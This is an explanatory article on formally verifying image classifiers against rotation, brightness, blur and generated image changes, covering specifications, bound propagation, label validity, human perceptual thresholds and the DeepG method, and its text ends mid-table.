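# Verifying Neural Networks Against Geometric, Semantic and Generated Image Changes

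## What a neural network verifier proves, and about which inputs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. The field developed around adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after someone has altered them slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Testing can find such images but can't show that none remain, whereas a proof can do so for the inputs it covers. For much of the field's history, those inputs were copies of one photograph with a little noise in each pixel. Images from a camera on a car or an aircraft vary in other ways, such as when the sun is low or the horizon is tilted, and researchers have since built sets of inputs meant to contain these changes.

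### Specifications and pixel balls

An image classifier is a function f that takes a list x of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and returns a score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. A colour image in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so x contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

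A specification states that for every input x in a set S, the network's output f(x) has a property P. When S consists of altered versions of one image, it is called a perturbation set. For a classifier, P is usually that the true label (the answer a competent human would give) gets the highest score. P can also be a numerical requirement, such as that a fire detector's score stays above its alarm threshold. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove or disprove that the network satisfies the specification.

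The standard perturbation set is the Lp ball around an image x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε}

Here ‖·‖ₚ measures the distance between two images and ε is the radius. With p = 2, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With p = ∞, the most common choice, it is the largest change in any single pixel value, so the ball contains every image in which each value has changed by at most ε, independently of the others. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps.

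To prove the classifier correct on the whole ball, a verifier has to show that the margin f_y(x) − f_j(x), the true class's score minus class j's score, is positive for every x in the ball and every wrong class j. Any x in the ball with a zero or negative margin for some wrong class is a counterexample.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if a counterexample exists whenever it fails to prove a property. Most verifiers are built to be sound, but completeness takes a lot of computation. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that complete verification of networks with ReLU neurons is NP-complete, and that all the complete methods it covers can take time exponential in the size of the network. An incomplete verifier runs faster, but when it fails, the user does not know whether the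 network violates the property or the method was too imprecise to prove it.

Both kinds rely on bound propagation. Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs, ẑ = Wz + b, and then replaces negative results by zero, z = max(0, ẑ). Suppose the verifier knows that the inputs of a layer lie between lower bounds l and upper bounds u. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight at its upper bound, so

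lower bound of ẑ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper bound of ẑ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Applying max(0, ·) to both bounds gives the range of the layer's output, and the next layer starts from there. At the end the verifier holds a box that contains every output the network can produce on S, and usually a good deal more. If the margin is positive everywhere in the box, the property is proved.

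The excess comes from losing track of how neurons depend on each other. Suppose a pixel x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both copy it, and the margin is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.1. The margin is then 0.1 for every x. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated values between 0.4 and 0.6, so its lower bound is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, and it can't prove that the margin is always positive.

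Linear relaxation fixes much of this by bounding each neuron with straight-line functions of its inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the example, both neurons then equal x exactly, so they cancel and the bound is 0.1. The bounds stay somewhat loose where a neuron's input can take either sign. If ẑ ranges from −1 to 3, the tightest straight line above max(0, ẑ) is ¾(ẑ + 1), which gives 0.75 at ẑ = 0, where the neuron's real output is 0. Complete verifiers remove that gap by splitting the problem into two cases, one with ẑ negative and one with ẑ non-negative, because the neuron is exactly linear in each. They bound both cases and split again wherever a bound is still too weak, a procedure known as branch and bound. With n neurons whose inputs can take either sign, there may be 2ⁿ cases.

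In practice, verification works rather well on networks of moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The tool combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor.

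Verifiers can also report a proof that is wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a proof. They generally catch a false proof only when a rival tool finds a valid counterexample, so some benchmarks contain planted counterexamples that are hard to find. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's results as incorrect and one of α,β-CROWN's, though a missing counterexample also counts as incorrect. Li and colleagues cite two teams who exploited floating-point rounding errors to make supposedly complete verifiers give wrong results. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

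Researchers summarise many such results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves safe over their perturbation sets. In figures that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, a network trained to be easy to verify classifies 83.54% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.58% of the images, so the true certified accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. At 8/255, a network of the same design has only 57.19% ordinary and 35.49% certified accuracy. Part of the loss comes from training the network to be easy to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a standing trade-off in which networks trained only against attacks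 keep more of their ordinary accuracy but are hard to verify.

### What a pixel ball leaves out

Those radii are tiny compared with everyday image changes. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. The L∞ distance between the two pictures is then 1, the largest possible, although a person would call them the same pattern. Adding 0.1 to the brightness of an ordinary photograph changes each value by about 25 steps out of 255, about three times the radius of 8/255. In Euclidean distance, the same brightening of an image with 3,072 values measures 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 (if no pixel saturates), compared with a radius of 0.25 in some of the CIFAR-10 results that Li and colleagues collected.

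Making the ball larger fails for a different reason. An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every image, so only a network that gives every image the same answer could pass. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large because, as Li and colleagues point out, it is enough to turn any image into uniform half-grey. The balls around two images with different labels then both contain this grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels.

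An L∞ ball has the wrong shape for describing brightness changes. All brightened and darkened versions of a photograph lie along a single curve in the space of images, because one number determines all 3,072 values. The smallest L∞ ball around the photograph that contains the changes up to 0.1 also contains every image made by changing each value separately by up to 0.1. A verifier that uses this ball must therefore prove a much stronger claim than robustness to brightness changes, and that claim may well be false.

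The alternative is to define the set by the change itself:

S = {T(x, k) : k in K}

T is a transformation, x is the original image, and k is a short list of transformation parameters, such as a rotation angle or a brightness offset. K is a box that gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define rotated, scaled and shifted images this way in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. The pixel ball is a special case with one parameter for every pixel value. A verifier cannot determine how wide the box can be before the correct answer changes.

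### Putting the change in front of the network

Existing verifiers take a network and a box of inputs, but S is a curved sheet in a space of thousands of dimensions. Treating the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network solves this. For a fixed image x, the transformation is a function g(k) = T(x, k), and composing it with f gives a new network f(g(k)). This network takes k as input, computes the thousands of pixel values as intermediate quantities, and outputs the same list of scores as before. The specification becomes that f(g(k)) has property P for every k in the box K.

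Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, set out this construction for colour, brightness, contrast and rotation. Brightness shows how little it can take. Adding an offset b to a pixel value xᵢ and cutting the result off at 0 and 1 gives

max(0, xᵢ + b) − max(0, xᵢ + b − 1)

which is two ReLU neurons. The new layer has a single input, b, and the photograph has become the layer's constant terms.

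Mohapatra and colleagues also measured how much the construction helps. For each kind of change, they used four methods to compute how large a change they could certify. They converted the change into a pixel ball, then into a box with a separate range for each pixel, then used the new layers in front of the network, and finally split the parameter's range into pieces and verified each one. The last column gives the size of change at which a grid search found an error, which is an upper limit on what any sound verifier could certify. The figures are averages for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons.

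| Change | Pixel ball | Range per pixel | Layers in front | Layers and splitting | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale 0 to 6) | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For lightness changes on the same network, the pixel ball certifies less than 1/500 as much as the full method, which comes within 10% of the upper bound. The full method suits rotation less well because each pixel's value changes jaggedly with the angle. Batten and colleagues argue that separate layers give loose bounds for rotation, so they bound each pixel directly as a function of the angle.

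Having few parameters helps largely because splitting their ranges creates fewer problems to solve. Cutting one parameter's range into 100 pieces makes 100 small problems, while cutting each of 3,072 pixel ranges in half makes 2³⁰⁷². The advantage shrinks quickly as parameters are added, since cutting the ranges of four parameters into 100 pieces each makes 100 million problems.

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verified part of an airborne wildfire detector that the company Elbit Systems is developing. The network takes two successive infrared crops of 25 by 25 pixels and returns a confidence score. One requirement was that strengthening a fire's signal, up to twice its original strength, must never push the score below its starting value. To encode this, the team put a layer in front of the network that takes one input, the strength s, and adds s times the fire's pattern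 to a fixed background. α,β-CROWN settled each of the 2,011 cases in under five minutes. It proved the property in 1,134 and found a counterexample in the other 877 (44%), where some stronger fire lowered the detector's confidence. Verification over a noise ball is not designed to reveal this kind of failure.

The other requirement, on blur, was that the score stay above the alarm threshold for every position of the fire within a pixel, every lens blur within manufacturing tolerance and every intensity in the working range, four parameters in all. The manufacturer's blur function contains operations that verifiers don't support, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and put that network in front of the detector. The verifier proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, with a limit of four hours per case.

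A generator is a network that produces images from a few numbers, and the construction allows generators that do more than blur an image. One benchmark in the 2026 competition places an image generator before a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. By comparison, VGGNet16, a standard image classifier in the same competition, takes 150,528 pixel values as input.

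### Proof, probabilistic certificate and test

A proof over S covers every input in the set, while a test covers only the inputs tried. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a search that tries a million rotation angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the network is right at 30° and at 30.00009°, it could be wrong at an angle in between. If 3,000 random draws from S all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one draw in a thousand would fail. S could still contain a counterexample, and an attacker would search for it.

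SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, samples the input set, refines the most extreme points it finds, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". In a results file, they look the same as another tool's proofs, and the competition scores them the same way unless someone refutes them.

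Randomised smoothing gives a third kind of result, a certificate that holds with a stated probability. The method replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original network would choose most often when random noise is added to the image. If that class leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image within a certain radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Computing the exact frequencies is impractical, so the method estimates them from samples, which leaves a small chance, typically 0.1%, that sampling error has made the certificate for that image wrong. A correct certificate covers every image within the radius, just as a proof does, so the 0.1% is not the share of those images that may change the answer. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

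Smoothing scales to large networks because it needs only the network's outputs, not access to its layers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the amount of noise separately for each image and reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs.

The wildfire detector's safety argument mixes these kinds of evidence. For 548 backgrounds, a verifier proved that the score stays above the threshold on every image the blur network can produce from the four-parameter box. Tests on a held-out sample showed that the blur network's error relative to the manufacturer's function was below the sensor's noise, but no proof bounds the error between the sampled points. Refaeli and colleagues list verifying the blur network as future work.

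## When a changed image keeps its correct answer, and how far a change may go

A robustness proof for a classifier covers a set of changed images, but someone has to decide beforehand that the original answer is still correct for all of them. The verifier does not check that decision. If the set is too wide, it contains images whose correct answer has changed, and a network can pass only by misclassifying them.

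Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make this assumption explicit with a labelling oracle O. The oracle is an idealised judge that returns the true label of any image, or the symbol ⊥ for an image that has none. In these terms, a robustness specification built from a transformation T, an image x and a box K of parameters is valid if

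O(T(x, k)) = O(x) for every k in K

The condition fails if the box contains a single exception. A judge cannot look at infinitely many images, so the argument that the condition holds has to rely on knowledge of the task.

### Cases that strain the definition

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) uses this example to argue that a digit reader should not treat all rotations as equivalent, although a program that outlines cell nuclei may. For a 6, a range of a few degrees is clearly valid and a range of ±180° is not, but no exact angle separates valid ranges from invalid ones.

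In between, people may well disagree about what they see. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers generated about 20,000 digit images that are hard for neural networks to classify and asked people which digit each one showed. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing control trials, they had 116,715 answers, about six per image, and recorded the distribution of answers for each image. When people's answers diverge, the image has no single true label, so a cautious specification ends its range of allowed changes before that point.

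A mirrored "turn left" arrow is a valid "turn right" arrow. Because an image can't be mirrored by a smaller amount, the specification has to exclude mirroring for such signs.

If a shift moves a digit completely out of the frame, the image is blank and the oracle returns ⊥. Shifting a 7 or a 3 this far produces the same blank image, so no classifier can satisfy the specifications for both digits. The half-grey image shared by two large pixel balls creates the same conflict.

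The correct label for an image can be based on human judgement or physical fact, and the two can disagree when the image is darkened. If the exposure falls until nobody could find a pedestrian in a picture of a road, a person would say the road is empty, even though she is still there. A network might still detect differences too faint for a person to see. Once every pixel value reaches 0, however, pictures with and without her are identical, and no network can tell them apart. For the darkest part of the range, a sensible specification may have to require a different output, such as a signal that the camera can't see.

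### Outputs that should change with the image

Many vision networks return a position, a direction or a steering angle instead of a class. Schuchardt and colleagues describe a network that predicts a trajectory from drone footage. When the drone turns and the image rotates, the predicted trajectory should rotate with it, and a network whose output stayed constant would be wrong. A task with this property is called equivariant. Their definition of robustness for such tasks is

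d(f(x), r⁻¹ · f(r · x′)) ≤ δ

for every rotation r (or other symmetry of the task) and every image x′ within a small distance of x. One rotates the image, runs the network, rotates the answer back, and checks that it lies within δ of the answer for the original.

When the transformation T is placed before the network f, its parameter k becomes an input of the combined network, so a verifier can handle correct answers that change with k. If the correct output is a known function h(k), the property becomes |f(T(x, k)) − h(k)| ≤ δ for every k in K. If h is linear, one extra layer can subtract h(k) from the network's output, and the verifier only has to bound the difference.

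Other changes should leave the output alone. Fog doesn't move the road, so a steering network should give nearly the same angle with and without it. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, work out how near from the geometry of the lane. Their simulated car is 2.164 m wide in a 3.5 m lane, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, makes the car's heading drift steadily, and after T seconds the car is off its line by

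y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an offset of 0.668 m corresponds to an error of about 0.84°. The least certain number here is T, which stands for how long an error lasts before the car corrects it. The team fitted it on one simulated road and reused it on another. The verdicts on the first road stay the same if T varies within a window whose ends differ by a factor of 1.7.

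### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

A classifier is oversensitive if its answer changes when the true label does not, and excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label changes. Robustness proofs address only oversensitivity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same answer and is therefore useless, even though no perturbation can change its output.

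They also built an example in which one classifier has both faults. The task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere, moving some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places it on the inner one. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length in the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Testing inner points only for oversensitivity would reveal neither fault.

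Tramèr and colleagues argue that, with an ordinary distance between images, no choice of radius removes both faults. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If a network is proved to keep its correct answer for x within a radius above ε\*, it must be wrong about that changed image. A proof with a smaller radius does not cover larger changes that keep the label, and the network may fail on those. Avoiding both faults would require a distance under which every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with another label. Given such a distance, one could label any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A perturbation set defined by a simple formula will therefore rarely contain exactly the images that keep their label.

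### Digits that changed meaning inside a certified ball

The same team tested this on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image while staying within an L∞ ball around the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit.

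Forty human evaluators then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a digit other than the original. All evaluators gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 unaltered images.

| Radius of the ball | Altered by | Images that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
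| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

In another version, the program could change only a small number of pixels, but by any amount. It succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The researchers then tested a network that another team had proved to have at least 87% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%, about the share of images for which people had not settled on a new digit. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with the evaluators 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but its perturbation sets contained images that people read as a different digit.

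Training for robustness made this worse. On images that people read as a new digit at radius 0.4, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five networks built to resist attacks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues explain that such networks still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so crude features such as the number of bright pixels help to identify an 8, and those features barely change within the ball.

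A radius of 0.4 is very large, and the result does not carry over directly to the 8/255 common for colour photographs. There is only slight evidence that a change within 8/255 can alter an image's correct answer. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports two low-resolution images altered within that limit. A network then classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and a lecture audience mostly agreed with it. But these were two chosen examples, and the audience had only a few classes to pick from.

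A transformation box can also include images whose correct label has changed. If a proof shows that a network classifies an image of a 6 as a 6 at every rotation from −180° to 180°, it also shows that the network is wrong when the rotation turns the 6 into a 9.

### Conventional ranges and noticeable changes

Papers on rotation commonly use ±30° for MNIST and ±10° for CIFAR-10. Shared ranges let researchers compare methods, and most digits and objects stay recognisable within them. But the papers give no argument that every rotated image keeps its correct label, or that the ranges match how far a real camera would tilt.

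An alternative is to base the range on the smallest change people notice. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025), a method for measuring how similar two images look, uses thresholds for just noticeable changes of about 2.3° to 3.2° for rotation, 5% to 7% of the image size for shifts and 2% to 3% for scaling. The usual ±10° for CIFAR-10 is three to four times the smallest rotation people notice. People can still recognise a cat when they notice it is tilted, so these thresholds give ranges that are safe but much narrower than most applications need. Software can't yet replace human judgement here either. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several automatic measures with human thresholds for shifts, rotations and scaling, and concluded that none of them reproduces human behaviour.

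### Measuring what people can tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how much an image can change before people start to make mistakes. They compared 50 transformations from two software libraries with a checklist of computer-vision hazards. Forty-five matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They chose eight for their experiments: colour-channel shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

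To put all eight on one scale, the team defined the visual change between an original x and a changed image x′ as

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1
Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite when people can't see the difference between the original and changed images. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. It equals 1 for perfect quality and exceeds 1 when the change improves the picture. Δv therefore ranges from 0, when there is no visible damage, to 1, when no useful visual information remains.

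About 2,000 people took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, five people judged each image in 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs, which gave 40,000 answers for changed images and as many for originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the level at which people did significantly worse.

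Each transformation got two thresholds, one for when people's answers became less accurate and one for when they stopped matching the answers given for the original images. For frost on ImageNet photographs, these were 0.84 and 0.91. The accuracy thresholds for the other transformations ranged from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy threshold for frost fell to 0.61, so a threshold applies only to the kind of image and task people were tested on.

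The team then turned the thresholds into requirements for networks. For frost, a network's accuracy on images with Δv up to 0.84 must be at least its accuracy on the originals. For Δv up to 0.91, its answers must stay as consistent as they are under the smallest changes. The team tested 13 image classifiers by sampling, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some missed by a wide margin, including a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes.

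Other failures were partly due to statistical uncertainty. ResNet50, a standard network, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The 95% rule adds 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives an upper limit of 1.45 points. A pass requires that limit to be zero or less.

These requirements concern averages, whereas a verifier proves a property for every member of a set. Hu and colleagues define accuracy as an average over randomly drawn images and transformation strengths. A network that misses one particular car under every level of frost can still pass if it does well enough on the others. The human thresholds are also based on averages. At Δv = 0.84 the group's accuracy had not measurably fallen, but frost may already have hidden a few of the cars completely. One can't simply give a verifier the set of all images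 with Δv ≤ 0.84, because some may no longer match their original labels.

The scale also shows why a fixed parameter range suits some photographs and not others. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening a bright image hides objects, while brightening a dark one can reveal them. If an object has pixel value 0.8 and its background 0.9, adding 0.3 makes the object disappear because both values are capped at 1. If the values are 0.2 and 0.3, the same offset gives 0.5 and 0.6, and the object is as distinct as before. A verifier needs limits on the offset, so someone would have to work out separate limits for each photograph.

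*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 participants, 14 transformations and 16 categories. Human accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply after a turning point, which differed between transformations. Beyond Δv of about 0.85, the three best networks recognised images with Gaussian noise more accurately than people did. A specification can therefore reasonably require better than human performance, which matters for cases like the pedestrian in the dark. The approach does not work for rotation or shifts, because VIF is only suitable for changes to pixel values.

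### Ranges from operating conditions

Engineers can also start from the conditions in which the system has to work, which standards for cars and aircraft call the operational design domain. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines one for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. This domain gives ranges for the aircraft's distance, its horizontal and vertical approach angles, and its yaw (nose left or right, −10° to 10°), pitch (nose up or down, −8° to 0°) and roll (−10° to 10°). Camera projection equations turn these ranges into runway positions in the image.

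Weather is harder to translate into image changes. Cappi and colleagues suggest ranges of contrast and brightness, but say that someone has to justify the translation. They limited their own analysis to clear daylight because the tool that made their images could not render bad weather.

Even the geometric ranges depend on judgement. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the runway dataset, allows pitch from −15° to 5°, yaw up to 24° and roll up to 30° far from the runway, with tighter limits on yaw and roll closer in. It also labels an outer band in which a parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the normal ranges found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the outer band, and one trained on both found 7,808, so the runway is usually still recognisable well past the edge of the operating domain.

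The range of changes therefore has to be wide enough to include the images the camera will capture in operation (coverage), but narrow enough to exclude images that could never occur or that need a different answer (validity). If the operating conditions include changes that alter the correct label, no single range can meet both requirements, and the required output has to change.

Ghalan and colleagues' work on steering shows how a set can fail on validity. They avoided pixel balls because one large enough to include a night scene would also include pictures that no camera could produce. They rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two with a strength s between 0 and 1. But they let s vary independently at each of 133 positions along a road, so the set includes drives on which the fog thickens and clears at the worst moments for the network.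 A network trained on all the conditions held its lane in fog and at night, but under the worst pattern of strengths its average steering error was about 1.2 times the tolerance, and it failed verification. That result is correct for the set, but real fog doesn't thicken and clear in such patterns.

The blended images did reveal an error above tolerance that checks at full strength would have missed. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average error was 0.37 times the tolerance with low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times the tolerance with a 60% blend. Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane in simulation. But those drives took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within tolerance, so the explanation is incomplete.

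### An illustrative range for a runway camera

The following calculation shows how such a range might arise. It uses LARD 2.0's limits for the last 2,500 m of the approach and its image format of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with a 60° field of view. The mounting tolerance of ±0.5° about each axis is invented for the example.

The focal length in pixels is 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887, so a point at an angle a from the camera's axis appears 887 × tan a pixels from the centre of the image. Adding the mounting tolerance to the aircraft's own movement gives these ranges:

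| Movement | Aircraft | With mounting error | Effect on a distant point straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | ±10° | ±10.5° | image rotates by up to 10.5° |
| Yaw | ±18.5° | ±19° | up to 305 pixels left or right |
| Pitch | −15° to 5° | −15.5° to 5.5° | up to 246 pixels up or 85 down |

If the claim concerns one known position and attitude, only the mounting error remains, and the ranges shrink to half a degree of rotation and about 8 pixels of shift. Treating yaw as a uniform shift is also an approximation, because a 1° turn moves a point by about 15 pixels at the centre of the image and about 20 near the edge.

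The next step is to check the label, which may no longer be correct at long range. At 6,000 m, LARD 2.0 allows the aircraft to be 3° to one side of the runway's centreline on a shallow 1.8° path, with its nose 24° off the runway's direction and 15° down. If the aircraft is also banked by about 24°, the start of the runway appears 506 pixels from the centre of the image, 6 pixels inside the frame. Half a degree of mounting error moves it about 10 pixels, out of the frame. Cappi and colleagues require the whole runway to be visible, so that corner of the parameter range needs a tighter limit or a different required output.

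The mounting error also limits the accuracy a specification can require. Suppose a network estimates the aircraft's yaw from the image. A camera mounted 0.5° to the left on an aircraft pointing straight ahead takes the same picture as a perfectly mounted camera on an aircraft pointing 0.5° to the left. For a given image, the true yaw could lie anywhere in a range 1° wide, so no network can satisfy a specification that requires an error below 0.5°.

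## Proving robustness to rotation, scaling, shear and translation

To prove robustness over a range of angles, such as −10° to 10°, a verifier needs a description of every image in that range. This is harder for rotation than for brightness because each pixel takes its value from a different part of the original image as the angle changes, so its value can rise and fall several times. Most methods that give a full proof compute simple lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value and pass them to an ordinary verifier.

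### How software rotates an image

Software rotates an image by working backwards from the new image. For each new pixel, it finds the point in the original that rotates to that position and uses the value there. Moving the original pixels forwards would leave some new pixels empty and give others two values.

Let (u, v) be the position of a new pixel, measured from the centre of the image. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, list the source points for the four standard transformations:

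| Transformation | Source point of the pixel at (u, v) |
|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | (u cos θ + v sin θ, v cos θ − u sin θ) |
| Translation by (a, b) | (u − a, v − b) |
| Scaling by 1 + λ | (u / (1 + λ), v / (1 + λ)) |
| Horizontal shear by γ | (u − γv, v) |

The source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the software has to interpolate. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

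I(u′, v′) = Σ p(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − n|)

Here p(m, n) is the value of the original pixel in column m and row n. The sum runs over the whole image, but pixels more than one place away from the source point have zero weight.

The pixel 10 places to the right of the centre, at (10, 0), has its source point at (10 cos θ, −10 sin θ). Suppose the original image has horizontal stripes near that pixel, with rows 0 and −2 white (value 1) and row −1 black (value 0). At 3°, the source point is (9.99, −0.52), about halfway between a white row and a black one, so the new pixel's value is 0.48. As the angle increases, the value falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 5.7°, then rises back to 1 at 11.5°. The curve has a sharp corner at 5.7°, where the source point enters a new cell of the pixel grid and so has a different set of four neighbours.

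Source points near the edge of the image move furthest. As the rotation angle goes from −30° to 30°, a point 13 pixels from the centre moves along an arc about 13.6 pixels long, which can cross many strokes or edges.

### Why the exact set is intractable and pixel intervals are too loose

The rotated image for any single angle is easy to compute, but the images for all angles form a curve through a space with one dimension per pixel value, 784 for MNIST. The curve's formula changes whenever any pixel's source point crosses into a new cell, which happens thousands of times between −30° and 30°. A verifier based on linear relaxation needs a convex region with flat sides that contains the curve. The more tightly the region fits, the more often the proof succeeds.

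The simplest region gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a 3 × 3 image grows or shrinks by up to 2%. The top-left pixel has a value of 0.55, and the three neighbours that can affect it have values of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. Interval arithmetic gives the top-left pixel a weight between 0.96 and 1, each adjacent neighbour a weight of up to 0.02 and the diagonal neighbour a weight of up to 0.0004. These weights give a range of 0.53 to 0.57 for the new value, although it never exceeds 0.55. The upper limit is too high because it uses the largest weight for all four pixels at once, a total of 1.04, when the real weights never total more than 1.

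Even with exact limits on each pixel, the pixels could still vary independently, as they do in a pixel ball, so the box would also contain images in which one pixel has its value for a 3° rotation and the next has its value for a −8° rotation.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) compared pixel intervals with a new method, DeepG, on MNIST digits that the network classified correctly. For rotations of up to 30° either way, intervals certified 7.1% of the digits and DeepG certified 87.8%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, intervals certified none and DeepG certified 77.0%. The paper also tested an intermediate method that also used linear bounds but computed them separately for each addition and multiplication. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG. Each operation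 loosens the bounds somewhat, and a rotation involves many operations.

### DeepG's three steps

DeepG avoids this build-up by treating the whole calculation, from the angle to the final pixel value, as one function. It encloses that function between two straight lines, which it computes in three steps. Balunović and colleagues illustrate the steps with one pixel of an MNIST digit and angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45°).

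The first step samples a few angles and fits the best line that lies on or below all the samples, where "best" means the smallest average gap. A linear-programming solver finds it. In the example, the line is 1.07 − 0.9φ:

| Angle φ (radians) | Pixel value | Fitted line | Gap | Final lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
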